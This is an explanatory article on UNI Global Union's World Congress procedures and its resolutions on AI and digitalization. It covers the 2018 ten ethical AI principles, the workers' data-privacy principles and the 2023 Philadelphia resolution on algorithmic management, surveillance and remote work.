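# UNI Global Union's World Congress resolutions on digitalization and AI

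## UNI Global Union and how its World Congress sets policy

UNI Global Union is an international federation of service-industry trade unions based in Nyon, Switzerland. Roughly every four years, delegates from its member unions, which UNI calls affiliates, meet in a World Congress to vote on policy and elect the leadership. The Congress texts that matter most for artificial intelligence are ten principles for ethical AI, which UNI says it adopted at Liverpool in 2018, and a resolution on digital transformation from Philadelphia in 2023. Both concern how workers are affected when employers use software to monitor, direct or replace them.

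### The federation

Four older federations merged to form UNI on 1 January 2000. Their members were clerical and commercial staff, printers, media and entertainment workers, and postal and telephone workers. Technology was part of the reason. *The largest global union*, a 2006 journal note, reproduces the founding rationale, which refers to "the impact of technology on increasingly overlapping industries". Telephone companies, publishers and broadcasters were moving into one another's business, and unions organised by trade increasingly faced the same employers.

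UNI had about 1,000 member unions and 15 million workers at its first Congress, according to Eurofound's *UNI holds first world congress* (2001). *UNI*, a profile by the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), gives more recent figures of 900 unions and 20 million workers in 150 countries. The workers are in cleaning and security, retail, finance, casinos, printing and packaging, hairdressing, telecoms and IT, media, post and logistics, social insurance, sport, agency work and tourism. UNI groups its members into 11 sectors and four regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia Pacific and Europe), with separate structures for women, young workers, and professionals and managers.

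Cleaners and bank clerks belong to UNI through their national unions, which affiliate to it. Many of these unions also belong to a national centre, such as a trades union congress, and the ITUC is the world body of those centres. UNI is one of the global union federations, which divide the world's unions by industry. It is not the biggest. IndustriALL, the federation for mining, energy and manufacturing, represents 50 million workers, according to *Organizing for a Just Future* (2025), a report by UE, one of IndustriALL's American affiliates. Public Services International puts its own figure at over 30 million. The federations supply these numbers themselves, so they are a better guide to rank than to exact size.

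### From motion to resolution

UNI does not appear to publish the statutes that govern its World Congress. The closest public rules are the statutes and standing orders of its European region, UNI Europa (2021). UNI Global Union's *Report of the Resolutions Committee* (2023) also describes how the World Women's Conference, held in Philadelphia in the two days before the 2023 Congress, handled its texts. The Congress probably follows much the same sequence, though its deadlines and thresholds may differ.

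A text starts as a motion. UNI Europa's conference agenda includes policy proposals from the regional executive as well as motions and amendments, and every motion must reach the regional secretary in writing six months ahead. In practice the leadership seems to do most of the drafting. UNI Global Union's *Motions and Action Plans*, the packet for the 2023 World Congress, contains ten motions, all from the World Executive Board, which governs UNI between congresses. The women's conference worked in a similar way. The World Women's Committee discussed the topics of all six motions before affiliates saw a draft. Affiliates then proposed changes, three unions in their own name and the others through their geographical area.

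| Step | UNI Europa's rule | World Women's Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Work on motions begins | Motions due six months before | Topics discussed May 2022 |
| Affiliates receive motions | Five months before | January 2023 |
| Amendments close | Three months before | March 2023 |
| Affiliates receive final texts | One month before | Late July 2023 |
| Delegates vote | At the conference | 25–26 August 2023 |

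The resolutions committee considers motions after amendments are submitted and before the vote. In UNI Europa it has at most twelve members, elected by the conference at its first working session. The committee can merge overlapping motions, redraft them or delete parts, but it cannot introduce subject matter that nobody submitted. It reports in writing on every motion, with brief reasons where practicable, and can recommend that the conference remit a motion to the executive rather than adopt or reject it. The conference then votes on the committee's report.

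For the women's conference, each region nominated one committee member, and a UNI staff official served as secretary. The committee met for three days in July, weeks before the conference. One of UNI Europa's areas had proposed a new motion, and the committee incorporated its content into the existing six. In August, delegates voted on the committee's recommendation for each motion. UNI Europa's rules also leave little time for debate on the resolutions committee's report, giving each delegate two minutes to speak, compared with up to five on most subjects. Most disagreements over wording are therefore likely to be settled before the debate begins, and an affiliate that wants to change a sentence about AI has to act months earlier.

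Voting in UNI Europa is normally by show of hands, with one vote per delegate and a simple majority. Larger unions send more delegates, though not in proportion to their size. A union with up to 5,000 paid-up members has one delegate, a union with up to 50,000 has three, and each further 50,000 members or part of that number adds one more. Delegations can call for a card vote beforehand if at least three of them ask for it and they have 25 delegates between them. Each delegation then votes as a block, with the weight of its whole membership. A union of 600,000 members would outweigh a union of 4,000 by 14 to one on a show of hands and by 150 to one in a card vote. If large and small unions disagreed about a text, the result could depend on the voting method.

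When the Congress adopts a motion, it becomes a resolution that guides UNI's work until the next Congress, nominally four years later. The Liverpool mandate lasted five years. Ryder (2018), in *ILO Director-General Guy Ryder's Speech to UNI Congress*, looked forward to the delegates' next gathering "in Toronto in four years' time", but they met in Philadelphia a year later than that. The plan the Board put to the Philadelphia Congress covers 2023 to 2027, and the last line of the programme in UNI Global Union's *Day Three* has delegates "look to Australia" for the following Congress. Older resolutions do not automatically lapse when a new Congress opens. On Palestine, for example, the 2023 packet contains only an instruction to "reinforce previous resolutions".

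### What a resolution binds

The sentences in a single Congress text usually differ greatly in force, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to look at who is supposed to act. For example, the 2014 Congress passed a motion on Israel and Palestine, which the Palestine Solidarity Campaign published in full. Under the motion, UNI is to convene meetings of its affiliates within the Israeli and Palestinian union federations. UNI and its affiliates "commit to support" actions such as divestment from companies that finance settlements. Congress only calls on employers and the two governments to act.

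UNI's own staff have to carry out World Congress resolutions. UNI Europa's statutes include implementing the Congress's decisions in the region's role, and they require its regional secretary to act in accordance with UNI's policies. Under the 2023 strategic plan, the results of organising work are to be reported to UNI's management committee, the World Executive Board and the regional executives. UNI's Organizing Fund and the resources of its solidarity support organisations are to remain dedicated to organising.

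Such earmarks are not standard, and the 2023 digital resolution has none. The Board therefore largely decides between congresses how much staff time and money technology receives. In Europe, at least, the Board determines what UNI pays towards the region's costs, and the region sends it a programme of activities and a budget for endorsement.

Affiliates are less tightly bound. They vote on the text, and the formula "UNI and its affiliates will" includes them, but each has its own members, finances and bargaining agenda. The rules of the IUF (2023), a sister federation for food workers, recognise the "full autonomy" of affiliates, subject to the obligations of membership. UNI's wording may differ, but the practice looks similar. In UNI Europa, the only automatic penalty is the loss of full voting rights for affiliates that fall more than six months behind with their fees. The regional executive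 can recommend an expulsion to the World Executive Board, but the European statutes name no grounds for it. They set no penalty for a union that signs a weak agreement on workplace cameras after voting for a strong resolution. Even the strategic plan has UNI "encourage", rather than require, unions to bargain for gig workers.

UNI's resolutions do not legally bind employers or governments. In its 2023 motion on peace, the Board called for a ban on AI-controlled weapons that operate without human intervention, but the motion places no duty on any state. Nor does a resolution oblige employers to open their algorithms to inspection. Such demands gain legal force only when a legislature enacts them or an employer signs an agreement that includes them.

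UNI secures commitments from companies mainly through global agreements, which are contracts with multinationals on workers' rights across their operations. UNI Global Union's *Service Workers Rising Together* reports more than 50 such agreements and protocols, covering over 14 million workers. A 2022 agreement with Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other companies, covers 410,000 workers in over 90 countries. Many of them work from home, so union organisers cannot meet them at a workplace entrance. Some unions have used the agreement to negotiate access to induction events and the company's internal communication system. The 2023 plan sets a higher standard for global agreements, asking for mediation and arbitration when dialogue fails. Without these procedures, an agreement still depends a good deal on the company's willingness to keep talking.

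### Why technology reached the agenda

UNI's Congress has discussed digitalization since its first meeting, in Berlin in September 2001. Delegates there debated protection for workers in what was then called the new economy: IT staff, people on atypical contracts, and those on zero-hours contracts, who have no guaranteed work. Eurofound records that the Congress compared zero-hours work to the queues of casual labourers at nineteenth-century dock gates. UNI's plans at the time included helping online workers keep in touch with unions. The main worries were insecure employment and losing contact with workers who had no common workplace, and concern about software that manages people came later.

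The "Future World of Work" has been a priority policy issue for UNI since 2014, according to UNI Global Union's *Rising together for decent work in the digital age*, the background report for delegates to the 2023 Congress. The 2014 Congress met in Cape Town from 7 to 10 December. UNI-MLC, UNI's Malaysian council, reported in its post *4th UNI World Congress in Cape Town, 7-10 December 2014* (2014) that more than 2,000 trade unionists attended. The Congress's theme was "Including You" and its call to action concerned pay, so technology was one debate among several.

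*Threat of machines worries union congress* (Bell, 2014), a report for the South African news site Fin24, gives the most direct account of that debate. Several delegates described jobs lost to machines and colleagues pushed into retirement. A German delegate cited Amazon as evidence that good jobs were also at risk, and wanted democratic, participatory structures: "We must determine our future or capital will." Representatives of Unionen, a Swedish union of professional workers, were less alarmed and thought new opportunities could balance the threats if there was more emphasis on education. Both positions remain in UNI's later texts, where it asks for a say over technology and for training.

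No text of a 2014 resolution on the future of work seems to be publicly available, so it is harder to establish what the Cape Town congress formally decided. Philip Jennings, then UNI's general secretary, wrote in the foreword to UNI Global Union's *Trade Union Responses to the Changing World of Work* (2018) that the report's mandate "grew from" the 2014 debates on "Including You in the Future World of Work". That makes some kind of decision likely, but Jennings was writing four years later, and Bell describes a discussion without mentioning a vote. It is safe to say that the congress put the subject on UNI's programme, but it is unknown whether delegates also agreed on specific demands about data or automation.

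The follow-up is better documented. WISERD's *The UNI Leadership Summit on the Future World of Work* (2017) reports that more than 100 experts, activists and academics met at UNI's headquarters in October 2017 for a leadership summit on the future of work. Jennings admits in his foreword that some people had wondered why UNI was spending so much time on the topic. He traces the 2018 study to an ILO conference in late 2016, where a fellow panellist told him that unions would die out. UNI then commissioned two Cardiff University researchers, Helen Blakely and Steve Davies, to find out how unions were responding. Their 25 case studies found some new methods, but often the breakthrough came from applying a traditional method in a new country or sector.

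By 2023 UNI's staff were writing about technology already in use, especially algorithmic management. The term covers software that uses data on workers to assign, pace, assess or discipline them. The background report's examples include call-centre staff who work at home under monitoring software, sometimes with a camera always on. Call centres already had targets, but a supervisor could listen to only some of the calls. Software can process all the data it collects and assess each worker in real time. The report attributes skipped breaks and physical and psychological harm to the resulting pressure.

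Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or code, raises a different problem. In a call centre, for example, a chatbot can handle some calls alone and help human agents finish others sooner. The background report sharply distinguishes generative AI, which could reduce the time a task needs, from algorithmic management, which pushes people to work harder without reducing that time. The distinction is less clear in the workplace, because if each call takes less time, a manager can raise the number of calls expected in a shift, and will probably use monitoring software to enforce the new figure.

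Where less labour is needed, the unions call for a just transition, which means managing economic change so that workers keep their jobs or income, or get retraining, and do not bear the cost. UNI also uses the term in its climate policy. The report notes that supermarket cashiers may have to take on different roles as self-checkout spreads. Under a just transition, the supermarket would negotiate those roles with the union before installing the machines and train the cashiers for them. If there was not enough work for everyone, it could shorten the working week instead of cutting jobs.

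## The 2018 Liverpool Congress and the ten AI principles

UNI's fifth World Congress met in Liverpool from 17 to 20 June 2018 under the theme "Making It Happen". UNI Global Union's *Making It Happen* (2018) reports that almost 2,500 union leaders attended. They elected Christy Hoffman, an American union lawyer, to succeed Philip Jennings as general secretary. On 18 June, many of them spoke about the future of work. Ryder, head of the International Labour Organization (ILO), heard plans, hopes and a good deal of worry in that debate.

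### What the Congress adopted

The motions that delegates voted on do not appear to be public. Ward (2019), in *5th UNI World Women's Conference 2018*, sent colleagues in Britain's Communication Workers Union the motions of the women's conference held a few days earlier, but not those of the World Congress. The Malaysian affiliates' account, UNI MLC's *5th UNI World Women Conference and UNI World Congress* (2018), lists speakers and election results and has nothing on AI. The main evidence for a decision is a sentence in the 2023 background report, where UNI Global Union states that it adopted the ten AI principles at the Liverpool Congress and describes them as the foundation of its work on the subject.

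The ten principles predate the Congress. UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is dated "11.02.17", which fits 2 November 2017 in American order. The European reading, 11 February, is almost certainly wrong, because the companion page, *10 Principles for Workers' Data Rights and Privacy* (2017), has the same date and draws on an opinion that EU data protection regulators issued in the middle of that year. Clarke (2019), in *Principles for AI*, a collection of such documents, gives December 2017. By 24 January 2018, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly rich countries, had summarized all ten in a post, *Ethical artificial intelligence* (2018).

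The Congress did not write the principles. It probably endorsed them, either in a separate motion or as part of a wider text on the future of work, but UNI may only have promoted them in Liverpool and later called this adoption. In his foreword to the Cardiff University study that UNI published in May 2018, Jennings listed ethical guidelines on AI among UNI's existing work. A 2019 UNI press release refers journalists to the principles without mentioning a Congress vote. Whether the Congress endorsed the principles affects their standing, because a Congress resolution, unlike a staff paper, binds UNI's staff.

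### The ten principles

The full Spanish text, UNI Global Union's *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, claims that automated systems could do more than half of current human work faster and more efficiently. UNI does not name the research behind this figure. It also sees benefits, such as robots that help care workers lift patients. Its key demand is that AI must put people and planet first. It wants unions to insist on information, influence and rights wherever managers base decisions on AI. It also wants unions and shop stewards to write the principles into collective and global agreements. UNI acknowledged that only a few company agreements worldwide contained such rights at the time.

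UNI sets few tests of compliance, but on most points a union could ask for evidence.

| Principle | Who would have to act | Evidence a union could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparent AI | Employers, developers | Reasons for a decision, and a route of appeal to a person |
| 2. Ethical black box | Developers | A log that people outside the company can read |
| 3. AI that serves people and planet | Developers, employers | A code of ethics and an environmental assessment |
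| 4. Human in command | Employers, developers | Names of those answerable for each system |
| 5. Unbiased AI | Developers, employers | Outcomes by sex, race, age and sexual orientation |
| 6. Shared benefits | Governments, employers | Pay and hours compared with productivity |
| 7. Just transition | Employers, governments | Retraining places and alternative jobs |
| 8. Global governance | Governments, international bodies | Union seats and a complaints procedure |
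| 9. No responsibility for robots | Legislators, courts | A person or company liable in law |
| 10. No AI arms race | States | A treaty and national bans |

UNI calls a system transparent if people can discover how and why it reached a particular decision. Publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient, since code can be too complex to reveal much. Under the principles, workers could appeal against an algorithm's decision and have a person review it, and employers would have to consult them about developing and introducing AI. UNI considers transparency a precondition for checking whether the other principles are being followed.

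The "ethical black box", a recorder comparable to the one in an aircraft, is the technical means of achieving it. In a robot, it would store every decision and the grounds for it, the robot's movements and sensor data, and information on the ethical considerations its designers built in. If a warehouse robot hit someone, an investigator could establish whether it had detected the person and kept moving. The idea works less well for software that has learned from data. A log can show that a hiring program gave an applicant 48 points and that the cut-off was 50, but it may not show why the applicant scored 48. UNI wants the box to be quick and simple to read but does not specify who keeps it or whether a union may open it. A complete record from a robot's cameras would also capture the people working near it, which is hard to reconcile with UNI's demand that employers collect as little data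 as possible.

The principle that AI should serve people and planet is the vaguest of the ten. UNI wants codes of ethics to keep AI compatible with human dignity, privacy and diversity, and AI to protect ecosystems. An employer could publish such a code without changing anything at work.

"Human in command" means that machines legally remain tools. In the OECD's English version, "legal persons retain control over, and responsibility for, these machines at all times". A company is a legal person, so an employer could arguably comply while software alone assigns Saturday shifts. The rights attached to the principle give individual workers more protection, particularly the right to an explanation when an employer uses AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Later texts involve humans more directly in decisions. UNI Europa (2019) defined the approach as humans remaining in control of all technology,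 and the 2023 background report calls for a person to take all disciplinary decisions. Other unions also used the phrase. The heading of industriAll Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy brief from the European manufacturing unions, includes the words "Humans must stay in command".

Bias is easier to test, because a union could compare how often a system shortlists women and men, or older and younger applicants. Bias by race or sexual orientation is harder to test, because many employers hold no reliable data on either and some are legally barred from collecting it. On sharing the benefits, UNI asks for national and global policies to narrow the digital divide but proposes no tax, wage rule or formula.

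For a just transition, UNI wants companies to take responsibility for the jobs they eliminate by offering retraining and other work, and governments to help those who still lose their jobs. It also proposes building an "8798" algorithm into AI systems, evidently named after ILO Conventions 87 and 98 on freedom of association and collective bargaining. The algorithm would check a system against workers' rights, and a system that failed would have to shut down. Software could plausibly enforce a rule on rest periods, but it could hardly tell whether a manager moved a union organiser to the night shift for operational reasons or as punishment.

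The proposed global and regional governance bodies would include developers, employers, researchers, lawyers and unions. They would monitor the transition and hear complaints, but could only recommend compliance procedures. UNI also called for a global convention on ethical AI, which it described as the most viable guarantee of human survival.

UNI refuses to assign responsibility to robots for a practical reason, which is that a courier injured by a delivery robot needs someone with money or insurance to sue. UNI wants the law to identify a responsible person in every case, a position taken from principles British researchers drew up in 2011. A British Standards Institute guide in Clarke's collection describes humans, not robots, as the responsible agents. UNI's version names "humans and corporations", so employers cannot leave the blame with an individual operator. How the employer, the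 manufacturer and the software supplier should divide liability remains open.

UNI also borrowed from the Asilomar principles, published in January 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. UNI's sentences on shared benefits follow the principles closely, but its position on weapons goes further. The Asilomar text only recommends avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. UNI wants to ban both these weapons and cyber warfare, though it defines neither. No employer could grant such a ban in a collective agreement, so an affiliate would have to lobby its government.

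Clarke finds a good deal of value in documents of this kind, but points out that they are not binding and cannot be enforced. The same is true of UNI's principles until an employer accepts them in a collective agreement.

### The principles on workers' data

The companion document, UNI Global Union's *Top 10 Principles for Workers' Data Privacy and Protection*, is closer to a draft agreement than the AI principles are. Its main demand is that workers and their representatives can access, influence, edit and delete the data that employers collect on them. Much of the detail comes from European data protection law and a 2015 Council of Europe recommendation on employment data, so the clauses are generally more precise than those on AI.

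Employers could not rely on a worker's consent as the legal basis for processing data. UNI does not explain why, but the usual argument is that few people feel free to refuse their employer. Employers would also have to tell workers about monitoring before it starts, including what data it covers, why they want the data and who receives it. Drivers and freelancers could take their ratings from one platform to another. Managers would have to explain important decisions based on data, such as those in recruitment.

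The strongest clause gives workers a veto over monitoring. If they suspect that it infringes their privacy or dignity, they can call for it to stop until the employer has proved otherwise in writing and they have approved it. For example, if a call centre wanted cameras in the homes of its remote staff, most data protection law would have the company assess the risks itself and then decide, whereas UNI's clause would require the workers' agreement once they had raised a suspicion.

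Other clauses are weaker than their titles. Biometric data, such as fingerprints, "must be exempt" according to the heading, but the text lets employers use it when no less intrusive method exists and safeguards are in place. Employers may also use devices that reveal a worker's location if they have a legitimate need and do not monitor people continuously. A joint body with trained shop stewards would oversee the data. UNI wants all of this in collective agreements, and where there is no collective bargaining, the employer is to set up the joint body.

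UNI's workers' data rights document is more clearly linked to the Liverpool Congress than its AI principles are. The Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, reported in its coverage of the Congress that UNI would present the document to employers everywhere, to become part of existing agreements. The article describes UNI's plan but does not show that the Congress voted on it. The document was still in circulation in May 2026, when the Portuguese union Sindetelco posted a translation, UNI Global Union's *10 principais princípios para a proteção e privacidade dos dados dos trabalhadores* (2026).

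### The case for bargaining

On 19 June Helen Blakely and Steve Davies presented their Cardiff University study to the Congress. UNI Europa's *New report shows that trade unions are more necessary and more relevant* gives as a key finding that collective bargaining is a remedy for digitalisation's ills. Hoffman used almost the same words in a letter of thanks, according to a summary by WISERD, the researchers' institute. In the written study, which UNI Global Union distributed as agenda item 8, Blakely and Davies conclude more cautiously that agreements "go some way towards mitigating the risks" and give workers some control over change.

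Their main example is ver.di, the German services union, which began negotiating agreements on digitalisation in banking and insurance several years earlier. The agreements combine protection against job cuts with training, limits on workload and rules for mobile work. The combination matters because a bank that cannot easily dismiss a clerk has more reason to retrain her. Ver.di considered national agreements insufficient, so it also worked through works councils, which employees elect to represent them within German companies. In France, a 2016 agreement at the telecoms company Orange covered 96,000 workers. It promised them training and a right to disconnect, and required the company to present its digital policy to the central works council every year.

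The researchers set out to find innovative union work and interviewed people involved in each of the 25 cases. Their method shows what unions can achieve, but not how often they succeed. The researchers did not compare the cases with similar workplaces that had no agreement, and they reported little on unions that tried and failed. Only five cases are listed under bargaining over digitalisation. Four are from Germany, Norway, the Netherlands and France, where unions could build on established bargaining institutions. The fifth is the Japanese union UA Zensen, which was proposing more AI to employers because of labour shortages. Several measures were too new to judge. Orange, for example, had not yet designed its training programme.

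Ryder told delegates the same day that the future of work "is not predetermined", so unions would have to win the one they wanted. He understood why they had spent decades on the defensive, since keeping what they had was better than accepting harmful change. But he compared this to reinforcing flood defences, and thought the coming transformation was too large for it to work. Technology was only one of the four causes he gave for that transformation, alongside climate, demography and globalisation. He spent more of the speech on the treatment of refugees and the decline of political debate, as the title of Education International's *ILO Director General denounces new brutalism* suggests.

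Ryder offered no evidence on which union methods work, but the Cardiff study provides some. It also complicates his contrast between defending and shaping, because ver.di's protection against job cuts is defensive but also influences how a bank introduces new systems.

### The OECD's AI Principles

In 2019 the OECD issued its own AI Principles, and UNI claims some of the credit. UNI's press release that year describes the Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, as taking part in the work "in cooperation with" UNI. The 2023 background report credits UNI with "a key role". The earlier description is safer, because many governments, companies and experts also contributed and no public drafting record seems to show which wording came from UNI.

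The OECD asks governments to ensure a fair transition through social dialogue, training and support for displaced workers, and to aim to share AI's benefits broadly. These passages resemble UNI's sixth and seventh principles, though they give workers no veto over monitoring. Hoffman called the OECD recommendation a much needed regulatory framework, but it is not legally binding. The OECD also lists UNI's text in its catalogue of AI tools, as OECD's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*. The entry has no use cases and carries a disclaimer that the OECD has neither vetted nor endorsed the contents.

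## The 2023 Philadelphia resolution on digital transformation

According to UNI Global Union's *2023 Annual Report*, 1,200 trade unionists from 109 countries attended the sixth World Congress in Philadelphia from 27 to 30 August 2023. The World Executive Board submitted a motion entitled "Rising together for a digital transformation with shared benefits for all". The motion has eleven points, lettered (a) to (k), and is one of ten in a packet that opens with UNI Global Union's *2023-2027 Strategic Plan*. The ten AI principles mostly describe what ethical AI should be, whereas the motion covers cameras, production targets, discipline and the cost of a home internet connection.

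### What is known about the vote

Only the motion's wording is publicly available. At first, UNI Global Union's *Congress documents are up!* offered the motions only to registrants with a password, and everyone else could see only the background reports. The three working days were closed to the press and public, according to *World unions gathered in Philly declare*, a report by the American left-wing news site People's World. UNI's account of the digital session, *Day 2 of UNI’s World Congress addresses urgent issues for workers everywhere* (2023), names the speakers but doesn't mention a vote or an amendment.

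Delegates very probably adopted the motion. UNI later refers to a "Resolution on Decent Work in a Digital Age", and the timetable in UNI Global Union's *6th World Congress Philadelphia 2023* (2023) suggests that this is the same text. Nine of the ten motions have a session with nearly the same title. The digital motion is the exception, and the only policy session left is "Decent Work in a Digital Age", apart from one on the Amazon campaign, which is part of the strategic plan.

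Amendments are harder to rule out, so individual words in the adopted digital resolution may differ from those in the motion. The packet was unfinished in at least one place, since the peace motion's list of countries in conflict ends with "Others to be determined". UNI Global Union also records that all of its regions had proposed changes to the women's conference motions that year.

### Who has to act

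The list opens with "UNI and its affiliates will", but most of the verbs that follow are "demand", "call for" and "insist". The resolution often does not specify whom UNI is addressing. The table groups the points by who could deliver them.

| Who has to act | What the text asks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | Collect and share good agreements and laws; monitor remote work | (g), (k) |
| Affiliates | Negotiate the effects of technology; campaign for the right to disconnect; help run training | (a), (f), (h) |
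| Employers | Share gains, avoid redundancies, test algorithms, bargain over remote work, give unions access to remote staff | (c), (d), (e), (i), (j) |
| Governments | Regulate the digital transformation; legislate on disconnection where bargaining falls short | (b), (f) |

The resolution sets no deadlines or numerical targets for affiliates and does not rank its points. The amount of detail on each point gives some idea of the Board's priorities. Well over half of the text concerns data, surveillance and remote work, while only one sentence concerns regulation.

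Under point (a), the first on the list, unions are to negotiate the effects of digital change and secure a just transition. The motion does not specify when the talks should begin. The timing matters because a company that has already bought scheduling software and trained its managers on it is unlikely to choose another system. In the background report, UNI Global Union recommends notice early enough to assess the effects on safety, production expectations, job security and privacy.

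The point on regulation doesn't specify a law, agency or minimum standard, so affiliates could support very different bills under it. The European Parliament has since sent the European Commission recommendations on the subject in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted the first binding global standard on platform work, though it will bind only the countries that ratify it. IndustriALL (2026) regards the standard as a precedent for the wider debate on AI.

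UNI's economic demands are more ambitious. It wants companies to share the gains of technology fairly and no worker to lose a job to it. Digital technology should "support, not replace, human labour", with shorter working weeks and retraining instead of redundancies. The demand for retraining implies that some jobs will disappear. A supermarket that installed self-checkout tills and moved every cashier to another role could probably claim to have complied, although the demands, taken literally, would rule out the tills.

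The motion does not address pay for shorter weeks. An employee who goes from 40 hours to 32 at the same hourly rate loses a fifth of her income, and would need a 25 per cent higher rate to make up for it. The demand for shared gains suggests that UNI has such a rise in mind, but an affiliate would have to write it into the agreement.

UNI also wants tests to help eliminate social bias from algorithms used in areas such as recruitment, pay and safety. The motion does not specify who should run the tests, how often, or who may see the results, so a software company could meet this demand by testing its own hiring program once before selling it. In the women's conference motions, which are stronger, UNI lists new algorithmic management tools among the things to campaign against, alongside precarious employment and unpredictable shifts. UNI argues that constantly changing rosters without guaranteed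 hours harm women most because they do more of the caring at home.

The right to disconnect means that employees can ignore work messages outside working hours. Affiliates can pursue it through bargaining or legislation, and UNI had already helped draft a model law with International Lawyers Assisting Workers, a network of labour lawyers. Unions also want all workers to have access to training courses, and they want a permanent role in managing the programmes.

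### Data, surveillance and production targets

Point (g), the most detailed part of the motion, commits UNI and its affiliates to collecting good practice on data, surveillance, AI and algorithmic management. UNI Europa has one such collection, a database of clauses from collective agreements. Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining* dates the database to March 2024.

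In the background report, UNI Global Union gives examples of the monitoring that worries it. Software may log keystrokes, track a worker's movements by camera or analyse a voice, and delivery drivers can have cameras pointed at them in the vehicle. Platform companies could not operate without such tools. UNI's public summary for the Congress, on its documents page, was milder and listed algorithmic management among the technologies whose benefits workers should share.

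The motion then sets out three principles, the first of which is that workers must demand "control and influence" over how employers collect, use, store and sell their personal data. A union with control could stop a sale of data, while one with only influence could argue against it. Employers would need explicit consent to collect personal or other sensitive data, such as a person's location, conversations or the content of emails. Workers would have access to the data their employer collects about them and to any algorithmic assessment of their performance. When they leave, they could request the deletion of data that still identifies them, but the motion does not state when an employer could refuse.

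The principle on surveillance requires transparency, proportionality and respect for privacy and safe work, and it also covers AI and algorithmic management that use the data. In the background report, proportionality means that monitoring matches a legitimate business need and that both sides consider less intrusive methods. For example, a shop deciding how many tills to open can count the people in the queue without filming the cashiers' faces. The motion's firmest limit would bar employers from observing anyone full-time by camera unless health and safety concerns justified it, as they might in a cash depot.

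The Board accepted that algorithmic management enables higher production targets and asked for transparency and negotiation to keep them fair and sustainable. The background report is stricter and recommends that a person, not an algorithm, decide the pace of work. UNI Global Union also wants employers to explain in plain language what their algorithms produce and to train union representatives, because a target is hard to negotiate if nobody can explain it. Under the same principle in the motion, employers should not rely on surveillance or algorithmic management to discipline workers "except in rare cases", which always require a human in command.

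As well as bargaining, UNI was coordinating a legal challenge to Amazon's surveillance in 2023. The challenge relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people access to personal data their employer holds. UNI also suggested using existing health and safety law against dangerous productivity pressure.

### Remote work

The background report estimated that 30 to 45 per cent of employees, depending on the country, worked remotely during the pandemic lockdowns. UNI expected many to keep working remotely and feared that unions would lose members and bargaining coverage among them. By mid-2023, UNI had collected 119 agreements on remote work in a database.

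Under the motion, employers could introduce remote work only after bargaining over safety and over support for costs such as equipment and internet access. Remote work would have to be voluntary, reversible and gender neutral, and employers would have to consider the risks of loneliness and depression. The motion does not specify who would bargain in a workplace without a union, where the rule would either block remote work or have no effect. Remote work is also reversible in practice only if the company still has an office within the employee's reach.

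Remote staff would have the same rights as their colleagues on site, and unions would have full access to them. The employer would have to share their contact details on request, even with a union that does not represent them in bargaining. This is probably the most useful clause for organisers, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand for explicit consent, because a private telephone number is personal data. An affiliate could avoid the conflict by having the employer forward the union's messages, or by letting staff opt out before their details are shared.

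Experience at Teleperformance suggests that access helps unions grow. UNI Global Union reports that unions there recruited through induction programmes in 2023 and roughly tripled in size in Colombia, the Dominican Republic and Poland. In Jamaica, the union grew from a few dozen members to nearly 1,000. Access was not the only cause of this growth, because UNI's Organizing Fund supported the campaigns and UNI trained local managers to stay neutral.

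### A call-centre agent at home

On the last day of the Congress, Mylene Cabalona, president of BIEN, a call-centre workers' organisation in the Philippines, said that most of the industry's work is at night, most agents are short of sleep and most earn less than US$300 a month (UNI Global Union, 2023). Suppose one of these agents works from home, and her employer keeps a camera on her for the whole shift, records her calls and uses software to score her tone of voice. The employer then raises her target from 60 calls in eight hours to 75, and the software sends her a formal warning after three low scores.

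The resolution would forbid the permanent camera, even if the company wanted to use it to stop agents from copying customers' card details, because fraud prevention is not among the exceptions. The automatic warning would also be unacceptable, since no person decided on it. The company would have to show the agent her scores if she asked.

The company could continue to record and score calls if the agent had explicitly consented, the system was transparent and the monitoring was proportionate. A supervisor could use a recording to coach her. The company and her union would bargain over the new target and over support for her equipment and internet connection. At 75 calls, she would have 6.4 minutes per call instead of eight, before subtracting breaks. The resolution requires a fair and sustainable target but defines neither word, so her union could accept the new target, reject it or ask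 for something in return.

Consent would protect the worker least, and UNI's earlier principles on workers' data had rejected it as a legal basis. The two texts are consistent only if consent is required in addition to a legitimate need, and the 2023 motion does not make that clear. The motion also does not protect anyone who refuses. An affiliate could negotiate both points, for instance by requiring the union's agreement before the company approaches individuals.

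The exception for "rare cases" could refer to how serious the conduct is or to how often the company uses its data for discipline. A company with 10,000 agents might use monitoring data to punish 100 of them every month and still call this rare, because they make up only one per cent of its agents. The background report supports the reading based on seriousness, because UNI Global Union limits such discipline there to "egregious or illegal conduct". Under that limit, a company could dismiss an agent recorded stealing card numbers, but not one who had a week of slow calls. The motion does not include the phrase, so negotiators would have to copy it into their agreements.

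Even a narrow definition would leave employers some discretion. Discipline does not obviously include a lost bonus, a worse shift or the end of a temporary contract, any of which could hurt the agent more than a warning. A supervisor might also approve fifty recommended warnings in a morning without listening to any of the calls. To be in command in any useful sense, the supervisor needs time, evidence and the authority to overrule the software, but the motion does not guarantee any of them.

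### Technology in the other motions

Several of the other motions in the packet also contain clauses on technology. Some go beyond the workplace and would require action by governments.

| Motion | What it asks | Who could deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | Negotiation over workers' data, algorithmic management, production quotas and surveillance | Affiliates, employers |
| Health and safety | An end to ever-increasing work intensity caused by algorithmic management; limits on surveillance tools | Employers, governments |
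| Just economy: monopolies | Breaking up, regulating or turning digital monopolies into public utilities | Governments |
| Just economy: finance | Transparent, fair and non-discriminatory digital tools | Legislators, companies |
| Just economy: trade | Consultation and agreement with unions on standards for new technologies | Governments |
| Peace and democracy: social media | Rules making companies responsible for disinformation that their algorithms spread | Governments |
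| Peace and democracy: weapons | A ban on AI-controlled weapons that operate without human intervention | Governments |
| Sustainable world | Data centres that use and invest in green energy | Governments, companies |

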